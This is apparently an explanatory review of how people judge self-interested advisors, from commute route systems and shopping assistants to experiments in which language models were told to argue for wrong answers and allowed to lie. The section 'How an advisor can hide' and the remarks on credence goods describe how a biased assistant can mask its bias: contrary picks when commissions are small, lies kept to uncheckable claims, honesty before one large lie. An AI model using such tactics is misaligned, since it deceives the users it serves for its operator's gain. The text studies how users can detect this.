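Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias appears even if a learner only samples an option less after a bad start, without avoiding it altogether. In his example, a learner tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is above the true mean, but only once more if it is below. In the commute, suppose following the advisor takes 52 minutes on average, the same as road 3. After two good trips, a driver follows the advisor ten more times, which dilutes the early luck. After two bad trips,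 the driver follows it only once more, so the bad trips make up two-thirds of the final average. Across many such drivers, the advisor's recorded time averages 54.3 minutes, and nearly six in ten drivers believe it is slower than road 3.

Taking account of sample size does not fully correct this. Denrell shows that learners who update by Bayes's rule are unbiased on average, but most still end up too pessimistic, while a minority are optimistic enough to balance them. He offers this effect as one explanation for why people tend to underestimate how trustworthy others are. The bias disappears with enough trials, but a user who has lost interest in an advisor may never have that many.

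Old evidence can also lose its value. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models a decision-maker who learns more about a series of related opportunities each time they accept one. If they reject even one, their knowledge returns to its starting level. This assumption would suit an advisor that is updated often, because a user who has been away for a while knows little more about the current version than a new user.

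The hot stove effect partly protects users from a self-interested advisor, because they keep testing whichever advisor they trust. It does the most harm to good advisors and to mildly selfish ones whose advice is still better than the user's own choice.

### Missing, late and flattering outcomes

A car owner whose garage uses diagnostic software has a harder problem than the driver, who at least learns how long each trip took. If the software recommends replacing a part and the car runs well afterward, the owner can't tell whether the old part was faulty, because the car would also have run well if it wasn't. The software's record therefore looks spotless however many of the repairs were unnecessary. Economists call such goods and services credence goods, because buyers can't judge their quality even after using them.

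The sampling trap is reversed when a car owner is advised to get a repair, because the owner learns most by refusing it and waiting to see whether the car breaks down. Collecting evidence this way is expensive and sometimes dangerous. An advisor that can identify which of its claims the user can never check could also limit its lies to those claims.

Late outcomes are nearly as bad. Suppose a pension adviser recommends a fund that earns its sponsor a commission and returns 1.2 percentage points a year less than an alternative. If yearly returns have a standard deviation of 16 points, the saver faces the same numbers as the commuter in the last row of the table, but each round lasts a year. Tracking both funds would help because their good and bad years tend to coincide, but reading the fee schedule would be quicker. Jones and colleagues add that many outcomes have several causes. A job application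 may be rejected because of poor advice about the cover letter or because a rival was stronger, and some historical or personal questions never get a definite answer.

Early outcomes can also make an option look better than it is. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, study a platform that repeatedly offers a user one of several products, some of which are misleading in this way. They call these products glossy. An example is a credit card with an introductory offer and delayed charges. An earlier working paper, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), contains the full model.

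Each product in the model is either good or bad. A good one never disappoints the user. An ordinary bad one disappoints at a constant rate γ, and a single disappointment proves that it is bad. A glossy bad one cannot disappoint until its gloss wears off, at a rate ρ. The user therefore takes an average time of 1/γ to discover an ordinary bad product and 1/ρ + 1/γ to discover a glossy one.

Suppose 1/γ is a month and gloss lasts a year on average. After three months, an ordinary bad product will have disappointed the user with 95 percent probability, and a glossy one with 15 percent. If the user started with even odds that the product was good and knew that half of all bad products are glossy, three months without a disappointment raise the probability that it is good to 69 percent. The user has applied Bayes's rule correctly and allowed for the possibility of gloss, but grows steadily more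 confident in a product that may be bad.

The platform benefits when the user overrates a product, because it sets each price at what the user currently thinks the product is worth. Acemoglu and colleagues compare a platform that knows no more than the user with one that has learned from other customers' data which products are glossy, meaning that they initially look better than they are. If gloss wears off quickly, the extra knowledge helps the user, because the platform avoids glossy products that the user would soon recognize as worse than they looked. If gloss lasts, the platform prefers those products, and its profits rise while the user ends up worse off than with the less informed platform. Adding products to the catalogue then harms the user further, provided that the catalogue is already large enough and the user's initial opinions of the products are similar, because the platform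 has more glossy products to choose from.

The damage depends on the model's deliberate assumption that the user learns from outcomes but infers nothing from what the platform chooses to offer. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a user who did draw such inferences could treat any departure from the most promising product as a sign of manipulation, which would leave the platform unable to use its knowledge at all. The pattern of offers could thus expose the platform at once, before outcomes eventually exposed the glossy product. The model is purely theoretical, and Acemoglu and colleagues leave to future research whether real users come to read offers this way.

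### Language models that were always wrong

Jones and colleagues directly tested how missing feedback affects people. Their participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence in every answer. The questions were hard enough that people in a preliminary test got 47 percent right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" in a chat window, one at a time for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

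In most conditions the advisor was a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and, in their published prompt, allowed it to lie. The first four conversations established its track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all four, in two, or in none. It agreed with the participant's initial answer twice and disagreed twice, so agreement did not indicate accuracy. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the main measure was how often participants switched to its answer.

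After excluding people who failed attention checks, looked up answers or rushed, the researchers had 123 participants in the first experiment, 128 in the second and 420 in the third, all undergraduates at one American university. For the fourth, they recruited American adults online, 263 of whom received advice. The table shows the share who switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

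| Experiment and advisor | Participants saw the right answers | Average confidence beforehand | Always right so far | Right half the time | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, language model | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, language model | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, language model | Yes | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, language model | No | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 95% | 25% | – | 6% |
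| 3, one-line hint | No | 95% | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4, language model | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, another participant | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | – |

When participants saw the right answer after each conversation, they learned to discount the advisor. In the first experiment, the always-wrong advisor persuaded 56 percent of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 35 percent in the fourth. The rate rose to 61 percent in the fifth, probably because the researchers had picked a question on which the participant was very unsure. Switching at random would have produced a rate of about 40 percent. So seeing the advisor get all four earlier questions wrong did not stop unsure participants from taking its word.

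When participants weren't shown the right answers, the model's track record made no measurable difference. The first two experiments ran at different times with different people, so other explanations are possible, but the third randomly assigned participants to the two kinds of feedback and had the same result. Chance could easily produce the difference between 48 percent for the always-wrong model and 38 percent for the always-right one.

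This result surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found that people can judge an advisor without feedback. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's study, for instance, participants received estimates of historical dates, and an advisor whose date is centuries off is easy to recognize as ignorant. It is much harder to judge an advisor who only chooses between two answers, and a language model can give plausible reasons for the wrong one.

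Participants did notice some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, the always-right model persuaded 83 percent of those who disagreed with it, while the always-wrong model persuaded 53 percent. Yet participants who had just resisted several false claims were as easy to persuade in the fifth conversation as everyone else. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. In terms of the learning rules, they rejected a recommendation without updating their estimate of the advisor's reliability.

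### What confidence protects against

Participants who were more confident beforehand were much harder to persuade. Among those who saw the right answers, the always-wrong model persuaded 61 percent of unsure participants in the first experiment and 21 percent of confident participants in the third, a rate no longer clearly above chance. Across the first and final conversations of all four experiments, each additional ten points of confidence reduced the odds of switching to a language model's answer by about 18 percent.

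Participants' confidence also affected how well they distinguished true claims from false ones. The researchers estimated that participants who were 50 percent confident were almost as likely to accept a false claim as a true one, but that at 90 percent confidence they were 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true one. With the one-line hints, which gave an answer and no argument, even confident participants accepted true and false claims at similar rates. It seems, then, that participants could recognize some of the false claims only when the model had to defend them.

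This protection is weakest on questions people know little about, which is where they need advice most. Confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether an answer is right, since 45 percent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. People who rated their expertise in a subject more highly were no harder to persuade, but those who liked effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

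### Language models compared with people

In the fourth experiment, some participants played the advisor, with the same instruction to argue for an assigned answer. Over all five conversations, participants ended up with the advisor's answer 83 percent of the time when the advisor was a language model and 65 percent when it was a person. The difference was already present in first conversations that began with a disagreement, where the figures were 83 percent for the model and 50 percent for human advisors. Participants were not told whether their advisor was a person or a language model, though 94 percent of those with a language model guessed correctly afterwards.

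A good track record helped only the model. It persuaded 90 percent of the people it advised after four correct answers and 55 percent after two. Human advisors persuaded 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. But these advisors were ordinary participants, and many did not understand the answers they had to defend. Even when they argued for a true answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the model. The people they advised may have discounted correct answers because the explanations were so poor. The comparison therefore doesn't show how a language model would fare against a doctor or an accountant with the same record.

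### Accuracy varied, motive did not

Each of the four experiments consisted of five short conversations in a single session, and participants earned nothing extra for right answers. More importantly, an advisor that is wrong every time is about the easiest kind to expose. A user who noticed the pattern could get a two-answer question right by choosing the opposite answer. A self-interested advisor would more likely be right most of the time. A user who is shown the correct answer to every question would need about 155 questions per advisor to tell one that is right 90 percent of the time from one that is right 80 percent of the time, according to the sample-size formula applied to right and wrong answers.

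The experiments also did not vary the advisor's motive. The researchers instructed both the always-right and always-wrong models to persuade the participant of an assigned answer, and varied only whether that answer was correct. Neither model gained anything by succeeding, and participants were not told about any interest that might have biased the advice. If participants learned anything about the advisor, it was how often it was right.

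After the first experiment, participants rated how likely two explanations for the advisor's false statements were, on a seven-point scale. Those who had talked to the always-wrong model rated honest error at 5.7 and a deliberate instruction to mislead at 5.9. They could not tell which explanation was right, even though they had seen the model fail four or five times with the correct answer on the screen each time.

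## Telling self-interest from honest error

The wrong answers in Jones and colleagues' experiments had no consistent direction. But most of a self-interested advisor's mistakes benefit the same party, and a user who can guess which party can learn from the direction of the mistakes as well as from how much harm they do.

### Updating a belief about the advisor

Suppose a shopping assistant recommends one of two brands every week, and one of them, the sponsor, pays the assistant's operator for each sale. The user thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the assistant is biased towards the sponsor. A biased assistant would recommend the sponsor's brand 90 percent of the time. An unbiased one would recommend it 50 percent of the time, because each brand is the better buy in half of all weeks. The user wants to infer the assistant's hidden advisor type, which is whether it is biased.

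Bayes's rule gives the new probability of bias after each recommendation. The calculation is simplest with odds, meaning the probability of bias divided by the probability of no bias:

new odds = old odds × P(recommendation if biased) / P(recommendation if unbiased)

The starting odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Each recommendation of the sponsor's brand multiplies them by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Each recommendation of the rival brand multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

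| Recommendations so far | Odds of bias | Probability of bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 for the sponsor | 0.45 | 31% |
| 3 for the sponsor | 1.46 | 59% |
| 5 for the sponsor | 4.72 | 83% |
| 5 for the sponsor, then 1 against | 0.94 | 49% |

One recommendation against the sponsor undoes almost three in its favour, because a biased assistant so rarely makes one.

Counting recommendations can be much faster than averaging payoffs, because recommendations contain no traffic noise. A commuter who compared travel times needed 44 days to expose a system that added 12 minutes to each trip, and 396 days if it added four. Suppose a fuel-saving system recommends road 1 on 90 percent of days and an honest one would recommend it on half of them. The driver can count for eight days and become suspicious if the system recommends road 1 at least seven times. This test wrongly flags an honest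 system 3.5 percent of the time and catches the fuel-saving one 81 percent of the time, about the same error rates as before. It takes eight days no matter how little time the bias adds to each trip. A driver who has stopped following the recommendations can still count them and learn about the system.

The direction of mistakes can also distinguish advisors whose advice pays off equally well. Suppose two assistants each recommend the worse brand one week in five. One assistant's mistakes favour either brand equally often, while nine in ten of the other's favour the sponsor. Users can't tell them apart by averaging outcomes, but they can note which brand each mistake favoured. Each mistake that favours the sponsor multiplies the odds that the assistant is biased by 1.8. A user who starts out thinking bias is 20 percent likely reaches 83 percent after five such mistakes in a row, or about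 25 weeks.

A user who has identified the bias can discount only the recommendations it affects. Say the biased assistant names the sponsor's brand whenever it is the better buy and 80 percent of the time when it isn't, or 90 percent of the time overall. This assistant is right in 60 percent of weeks, so a user who tracks only its overall accuracy will judge it mediocre. But its recommendations of the rival brand are always right, while those of the sponsor's brand are right only 56 percent of the time. The user can accept a recommendation of the rival brand without checking and compare prices when the assistant recommends the sponsor's.

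### When the direction misleads

All of this depends on knowing how often an honest advisor would name the sponsor's option. If the sponsor's brand really is the better buy in 80 percent of weeks, an honest advisor is hard to tell from a biased one. Five recommendations of the brand in a row then raise the probability of bias from 20 to only 31 percent, and a counting test as strict as the driver's needs about 83 rounds instead of eight. Users who see outcomes can avoid this problem by counting only the advisor's mistakes, but many users don't see them.

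Errors in one direction also don't prove intent to mislead. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (2025), which deals with political sources, treats bias and expertise as separate properties that people track. A biased source tends to call claims true when they suit its side and false when they suit the other. The source may be lying, or it may sincerely believe what it says because of biased reasoning or one-sided information. Both produce the same pattern, so a user who sees only the pattern can tell bias from random error but can't tell whether the source is lying.

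Self-interest and honest error can be hard to separate in human advisors, even in principle, because having an interest affects how people judge evidence. In *How Do Incentives Lead to Deception in Advisor–Client Interactions* (2012), advisors who stood to gain rated information that supported their interest at 8.09 on average, compared with 7.53 among advisors with nothing to gain. The two groups rated conflicting information almost identically. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but the difference between 8.09 and 7.53 on its own was not. An advisor influenced in this way could give slanted advice and honestly deny that it was slanted.

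### How an advisor can hide

A biased advisor can restore its reputation by sometimes recommending a rival, since one such recommendation offsets almost three for the sponsor. Suppose the shopping assistant names the sponsor's brand in eight weeks out of eleven and the rival in the other three. The user's odds that the assistant is biased change by a factor of 1.8⁸ × 0.2³, or 0.88, so the probability of bias falls slightly, from 20 to 18 percent.

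The assistant can also choose to forgo commissions in the weeks when they are smallest. If the sponsor pays 10 euros for a sale in eight of the weeks and 1 euro in the other three, contrary recommendations in those three weeks cost the operator 3 euros out of a possible 83. A user who knew the commissions could count only the eight 10-euro weeks, which would put the probability of bias at 96 percent. A user who didn't know them would give a recommendation that forgoes 1 euro the same weight as one that forgoes 10. An advisor could go further and stay honest for a long time before telling one large, profitable lie.

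The user's mistake here is to expect stronger bias than the assistant shows. A user who expects a biased assistant to name the sponsor 90 percent of the time will, on average, never grow suspicious of one that names it 73 percent of the time. A user who expects 73 percent will eventually detect the bias, but will need about 40 recommendations on average to be 95 percent certain, compared with about 12 for an assistant that names the sponsor 90 percent of the time.

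### The advisor-guesser experiment

People take changes of advice as a sign of honesty, but they also hold them against the advisor. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) studied both reactions in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don’t*, with 262 students from a participant pool at Waseda University in Japan. They were thinking of public health experts, whom citizens suspect of an agenda if their advice never changes and of ignorance if it does.

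In their game, a virtual pot is either blue or red, with equal probability. A blue pot contains three blue balls and two red ones, and a red pot contains the reverse. In each round, the advisor draws three balls, returning each to the pot before drawing the next, and sends the other player, the guesser, a hint of "blue" or "red". The guesser then guesses the pot's colour. The pot stays the same for the whole game, so the advisor's evidence accumulates. Neither player learns the pot's colour until the end, so the guesser can judge the advisor only by the pattern of hints.

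An unbiased advisor earned points when the guess was right. A blue-biased advisor earned points whenever the guesser said blue, and a red-biased one whenever the guesser said red. Depending on the condition, the advisor had a 50, 80 or 100 percent chance of being unbiased, and the two biases were equally likely. Guessers knew these chances but not which type of advisor they had. In ten-round games, each correct guess added ten percentage points to the guesser's chance of winning 500 yen.

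In theory, a guesser with no other information should follow every hint, however likely bias is. A biased advisor's hint is right half the time, because the bias is as likely to be towards the right colour as the wrong one, and an unbiased advisor's hint is right more often than that. In the first round, for example, the majority of three balls matches the pot 64.8 percent of the time, so if half of all advisors are unbiased, a hint is right 57 percent of the time.

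When a human advisor might be biased, guessers followed the advisor's hint only about 75 percent of the time. Kamijo and colleagues estimated how reversing or repeating a hint affected the odds that the guesser would follow it. The table converts their estimates into percentages. An asterisk marks estimates that were not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Advisor | Guessers | Rounds | Change in odds after a reversal | Change in odds per repetition |
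|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, possibly biased | 42 | 10 | −57% | −22% |
| Human, possibly biased, guesser also draws a ball | 41 | 10 | −25%* | −20% |
| Human, certainly unbiased | 19 | 20 | −61% | +20%* |
| Computer, possibly biased | 40 | 20 | −53% | −6%* |
| Computer, certainly unbiased | 18 | 20 | −42%* | +29%* |

These estimates imply that, in the sixth round, a typical guesser with a possibly biased human advisor has an 85 percent chance of following a hint that the advisor has given twice in a row. The chance is 75 percent just after a reversal and 68 percent if all six hints have been the same. Repetition made no clear difference when guessers knew that the advisor was unbiased, which supports the idea that they otherwise read repetition as a sign of bias. Reversals still reduced compliance with unbiased advisors, which is consistent with guessers taking reversals as a sign that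 the advisor didn't know much.

The evidence for the two penalties is weaker than the pooled figures suggest. Repetition clearly reduced compliance only when half the advisors were unbiased, and reversals had no statistically significant effect at either level of possible bias when each level was analyzed separately. Kamijo and colleagues describe the study as partly exploratory and did not register their analysis in advance.

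### Was it a mistake to ignore the hints?

The prediction of full compliance assumes that an unbiased advisor bases each hint on all the balls drawn so far. In 89.5 percent of cases, unbiased human advisors instead recommended the majority colour among the latest three balls. When advisors do this, each hint is new evidence, and a guesser does best to follow the majority of hints. If an advisor known to be unbiased sends five blue hints and then a red one, the probability that the pot is blue is still about 92 percent. Guessers who resisted reversals may therefore have been responding sensibly to advisors who relied on recent draws.

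Kamijo and colleagues point out that this doesn't justify the penalty for repetition, since a long run of blue hints from such an advisor is still evidence for blue. But that evidence may be very weak. Suppose half the advisors are biased and never change their hint, while the unbiased ones base theirs on the latest three balls. An unbiased advisor would send ten identical hints about 1.3 percent of the time, so after ten the guesser can be almost sure that the advisor is biased, and the hint has a 50.6 percent chance of being right. Guessing the other colour in that round costs less than one yen on average. Guessers may therefore have lost much less than the gap between 75 and 100 percent compliance suggests.

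The experiment also shows that a sign of honesty can be unreliable. In theory, biased advisors never reverse a hint, so a single reversal proves that the advisor is unbiased. In practice, biased human advisors reversed their hints an average of 2.9 times in ten rounds and unbiased ones 3.7 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the end, guessers chose between bets that revealed how likely they thought it was that their advisor was unbiased. Each reversal raised this estimate by about 1.5 percentage points. After accounting for the number of reversals, having a biased advisor lowered it by 3.5 points, which could also be due to chance. A biased advisor could therefore gain some trust by occasionally reversing the hint, though guessers penalized reversals when they happened.

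### A ball of one's own

Some guessers drew one ball from the pot in every round, which gave them a reason to reject hints that would otherwise be worth following. An advisor who considers all the evidence and switches from red to blue must have seen a tie or a slight lead for red one round earlier, so blue now leads by at most three balls. A guesser who has drawn four more red balls than blue should therefore stay with red, even though the switch suggests that the advisor is honest.

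In theory, this extra information could damage communication so much that guessers end up worse off. Kamijo and colleagues found no sign of that. Guessers followed hints about as often as they did without the extra ball, but they followed fewer wrong ones because they checked hints against their own draws. The odds of following a hint were about six times higher when it agreed with the guesser's running tally than when it didn't, while agreement with the latest ball alone made no difference. The share of correct guesses was about ten percentage points higher with the extra ball, though the increase could be due to chance.

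### People followed biased computers more than biased humans

In the conditions with a computer advisor, the instructions explained exactly how it would behave. A blue-biased program was set to send "blue" regardless of the balls it drew, a red-biased one to send "red", and an unbiased one to send the more probable colour given all the balls it had drawn. Each sent the opposite colour 10 percent of the time, so a biased program named its own colour 90 percent of the time, the same rate as for the biased shopping assistant in the earlier example.

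Guessers followed biased humans 67 percent of the time and biased programs 82 percent of the time, a difference of 15.2 points with a standard error of 6.7. Kamijo and colleagues suggest that this is because people see programs as free of hidden agendas. Two details of their study count against this explanation. The instructions said that a program might be biased, and guessers advised by a program were, if anything, less convinced that their adviser was unbiased than those advised by a human, by 5.6 percentage points after allowing for the number of reversals. This figure is hard to interpret because the games with programs were twice as long as those with possibly biased humans and gave more opportunities for reversals, but it is not evidence that people thought better of the programs' motives.

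Another explanation is that the published rules made it easier to see that following was the best policy. A guesser who doesn't know the advisor's type and has no other information should follow a program's hints. Guessers with program advisors did so 82 percent of the time, which was closer to the theoretical optimum than guessers with human advisors came. The programs also used all the evidence, so their latest hint was more informative than a human's. Kamijo and colleagues did not test a program with secret rules, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being a machine from the effect of being fully explained. This distinction matters for commercial assistants because their operators may not explain them at all.

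Only 44 guessers had a biased advisor of either kind, so the difference itself is uncertain. The claim that programs escape the penalties is also too strong, because reversals by possibly biased programs still roughly halved the odds of compliance. The paper's separate results for programs that were unbiased 50 and 80 percent of the time are identical in every digit, probably because of a copying error, so they can't show whether the likelihood of bias mattered.

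### Keeping a separate record of the advisor

Psychologists have modelled how people learn about an advisor when they do see outcomes. In *Associative learning of social value* (Behrens, Hunt and colleagues, 2008), people chose between two colours while learning how often each colour won and how often a partner's advice was right. They believed the partner was a real person, but a computer generated the advice. In *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information* (Brazil, Hunt and colleagues, 2013), 36 women did the same task. Each colour was worth a random number of points from 1 to 100 if it won. The chance that blue would win and the chance that the advice was right each changed several times over 290 rounds, independently. A cover story explained that the partner might have reasons to give helpful or unhelpful advice and that this could change.

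Because the two chances varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each influenced choices. Behrens and colleagues found that people learned about the partner by the same kind of trial-and-error updating that they used for the colours, with activity in neighbouring but separate parts of the brain. The model keeps one probability, s, that the advice is right and another, g, that the recommended colour will win according to its own record. In its simplest form, it combines them as follows:

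P(recommended colour wins) = s × g / (s × g + (1 − s) × (1 − g))

If the partner is right 70 percent of the time but the recommended colour wins only 30 percent of the time, the two cancel out, giving a combined estimate of 50 percent. The full version in Brazil and colleagues also weights each source, and the weights vary from person to person. Women who rated themselves better at charming and manipulating others gave the partner's advice less weight.

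This model differs from one that records the payoff from following advice. If the partner is right only 20 percent of the time and the colours win equally often, the user picks the colour the partner didn't recommend and wins 80 percent of the time. A reliably misleading advisor is therefore as useful as a reliably helpful one. The user also updates s in every round, whether or not they took the advice, because the screen always shows the winning colour. That avoids the hot stove effect, but few users outside the laboratory see the results of options they didn't choose.

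People may not make full use of a dishonest source. In *Neural representations of honesty predict future trust behavior* (2019), advisers told participants the number on a card. Participants were more likely to choose a card when an honest adviser named a high number than when a dishonest one did, and less likely when an honest adviser named a low number. They gave the dishonest adviser's advice less weight, as if it contained little information.

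### Advisers whose incentives changed

The partner in that line of research had no real motive, but *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues, 2014) gave the advisor one. In the study, 16 pairs of men sat facing each other for 192 rounds. The player bet on blue or green using a pie chart that showed the true odds, which were never better than 75 to 25. The advisor received a tip that correctly predicted the result 80 percent of the time, and then held up a blue or green card.

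Players gained a point for each correct bet and lost one for each wrong bet, with bonuses for finishing above 65 and above 115 points. The adviser earned 20 Swiss francs if the player finished between 35 and 50 points, or 10 francs if the player finished between 95 and 110. The adviser therefore had a financial reason to help the player reach 35 points and then mislead them. If the player saw through this and got past 50, the adviser had a reason to help again until the player reached 95. The player knew that the adviser had incentives that might change, but not what they were.

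Diaconescu and colleagues compared 12 models of the players' choices. The best one has three levels, which represent whether the current advice is accurate, how inclined the adviser currently is to help, and how quickly that inclination is changing. When the adviser seems to be changing course, the player in the model learns faster from each result and chooses less predictably. This model had an estimated 78 percent probability of being the right one for a randomly chosen player, compared with less than 2 percent for the equivalent model with a constant step size. Its estimates also matched players' answers when the researchers asked, eight times during the game, whether the adviser was being helpful, misleading or uninformative.

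Four advisers tried to help throughout and gave correct advice 85 percent of the time. Nine switched between helping and misleading as their incentives changed, and were right 74 percent of the time. The other three gave nearly random advice from the beginning and were right 56 percent of the time. They were the only advisers to earn 20 francs. Their players soon relied almost entirely on the pie chart. Discounting the advice was the right response, but these advisers still got what they wanted because the chart alone didn't give players enough information to pass 50 points.

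### Do these models show that people infer motives?

Diaconescu and colleagues describe their model as tracking intentions, but its middle level represents only the adviser's tendency to give accurate advice. The model does not include incentives such as a sponsor, a commission or a target range, so it would produce the same estimates for an adviser with a faulty source of tips as for one who misleads deliberately.

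In their control task, the adviser wore a blindfold and picked cards from six decks, some right 80 percent of the time and others 20 percent. The advice had no intention behind it, but a three-level model again described the players better than the simpler models. People evidently use this kind of learning for any source whose reliability changes. Players bet correctly 64 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent with a sighted adviser, and gave the advice less weight. A sense of instability clearly made their choices less predictable only when the adviser was sighted. These differences may reflect intention, but the accuracy of the advice also followed a different pattern in the two tasks.

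Later versions of the game mention both explanations but don't test whether people can tell them apart. *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* (2024) told players that wrong advice could be a mistake or could come from the advisor's different incentives. *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition* (2026) distinguishes changes in an advisor's strategy from noise within a strategy, such as being honest 60 or 80 percent of the time. A user could use that distinction to look for a motive by checking whether wrong advice becomes more common when misleading becomes profitable, since the rate of honest errors should stay much the same. But the user has to know when the incentives changed, which the players in these games did not.

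### The objection that users cannot tell the difference

The advisor-guesser experiment is the most direct evidence for this objection. In every condition, guessers followed correct hints more often than wrong ones, and the gap was widest when they knew the advisor was unbiased. When a human advisor might be biased, they followed fewer of the correct hints and still followed a relatively large share of the wrong ones. Kamijo and colleagues conclude that guessers had difficulty telling honest errors from manipulation.

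The narrower gap may not reflect a failure of reasoning. A wrong hint from an unbiased advisor often stands out because most of that advisor's other hints name the right colour, whereas a biased advisor's wrong hints look like the rest. Even a perfect reasoner would find the biased advisor's wrong hints harder to reject, so the experiment shows how little information the hints contained as much as how poorly people read them. The games with an unbiased human were also twice as long, which gave guessers more hints to compare.

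The fixed pot makes the problem unusually hard, because an honest advisor who learns that the pot is blue will keep saying so, just as a blue-biased one would. Over ten rounds, unbiased programs reversed their hints 2.6 times on average and biased ones 2.1 times. Repeating the same advice is much stronger evidence of bias when the right answer keeps changing, as it does for a commuter or a weekly shopper, provided the user knows that the circumstances have changed.

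There are other reasons to doubt that people do much of this calculation in everyday life. *Mechanisms of mistrust* (2025), a study of how people learn which sources misinform them, cautions that Bayesian learning may explain only a small part of whom people trust. Motivated reasoning may matter more, and people also hear about a source's reliability from other sources, whose reliability they have to judge too.

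Still, users can sometimes avoid bad advice without working out the advisor's motive, which researchers on trust in automation treat as a judgement about the system's purpose. On average, guessers who drew their own balls from the pot were as inclined to think their advisor unbiased as those who didn't. But they followed fewer wrong hints, because the red and blue balls they drew were evidence about the pot, whatever the reason for the advisor's mistake.

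## How trust and reliance change with experience

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes three bases for trusting a machine: performance, process, and purpose. Performance is how reliably the system does its job. Process is how it works and whether that method suits the task. Purpose is why its makers built it and whether their intention fits the user's.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, earlier described three similar bases for trusting a person. Ability means having the relevant skills, integrity means keeping to principles the truster accepts, and benevolence means acting in the truster's interest.

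| Trust in a machine | Trust in a person | How a navigation system could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Ability | Its map is out of date, so its routes are slow |
| Process | Integrity | It claims to use live traffic data but uses last year's averages |
| Purpose | Benevolence | It picks routes to save fuel when the driver wants to save time |

Process and integrity match least closely, because a sound method is different from honest principles. But both give the user a reason, independent of past results, to expect good results.

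The problem with a self-interested advisor is its goal, which differs from the user's. A route advisor designed to save fuel may have live data, an excellent method and a perfect record at saving fuel, but the driver sees only late arrivals, which look like poor performance.

Researchers studying trust in automation have mostly varied how well the machine performs. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) count more than two dozen factors that researchers have linked to trust. Their examples of machine features include reliability, transparency, the timing and size of errors, and how human the machine looks. None of their examples concerns whose interests the machine serves. Srinivasan and Thomason say they study only trust in performance, although a standard questionnaire they describe also covers the developers' intentions. Most of the evidence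 below therefore concerns accidental errors rather than self-interested advice.

Users of a self-interested advisor also need to vary their trust from one recommendation to the next, because much of its advice is good. Lee and See call this specificity, and distinguish it from calibration, the overall match between trust and what the system can do. A driver with well-calibrated but unspecific trust would trust the fuel-saving system moderately every morning. The driver would do better to trust it fully when the road that saves fuel is also the faster one, and hardly at all otherwise. Most experiments and models still reduce trust to a single number.

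### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang's model keeps two totals for each user, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. The predicted level of trust is

trust = α / (α + β)

This is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a quantity between 0 and 1. After each task, one of the totals grows:

after a success: new α = old α + success weight

after a failure: new β = old β + failure weight

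The two weights and the two starting totals vary from person to person. The starting totals determine both how favourable the user's first opinion is and how firmly the user holds it. Totals of 2 and 1 give a trust of 0.67, as do totals of 20 and 10, but a first failure of weight 3 lowers trust to 0.33 in the first case and to 0.61 in the second.

Here is a user who starts at 2 and 1, with a success weight of 1 and a failure weight of 3:

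| Experience | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ten successes | 12 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Then one failure | 12 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Then 36 more successes | 48 | 4 | 0.92 |

A user whose good experiences outweigh the bad by 12 to 1 needs 36 successes to regain the trust lost after one failure. This is partly because failures weigh more than successes. Even if both weighed the same, the user would still need 12 successes to restore that ratio.

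After a failure, trust falls by current trust × failure weight / (α + β + failure weight). A failure therefore lowers trust more when trust is high and less when the history is long. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), which used a different model, also found that people who trusted a robot more lost more trust when it failed. The robot cleared objects such as water bottles and a wine glass off a table, and a person could let it work or step in. Trust rose gradually as the robot succeeded and dropped when it failed.

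If the advisor's success rate r never changes, trust settles at

r × success weight / (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

When successes have a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 3, trust settles at 0.75 for an advisor that succeeds 90 percent of the time, 0.57 for one that succeeds 80 percent of the time, and 0.44 for one that succeeds 70 percent of the time. These levels of trust may still be appropriate, since the weights are sensible for a user who loses three times as much from a failure as they gain from a success.

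The tally, like the simple average of travel times, weights old and recent failures equally, so a user like this would be slow to react if a good advisor started giving bad advice.

The model also doesn't account for motive. A suspicious user might weigh self-serving mistakes more heavily than honest ones, but Guo and Yang had no data to estimate this difference because none of their machines' errors were self-serving.

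### Failures count for more, but people differ

The model was tested on 39 people who had each flown four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. An automatic detector, set to a reliability of 70, 80 or 90 percent, warned them of threats. Participants completed 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after each one.

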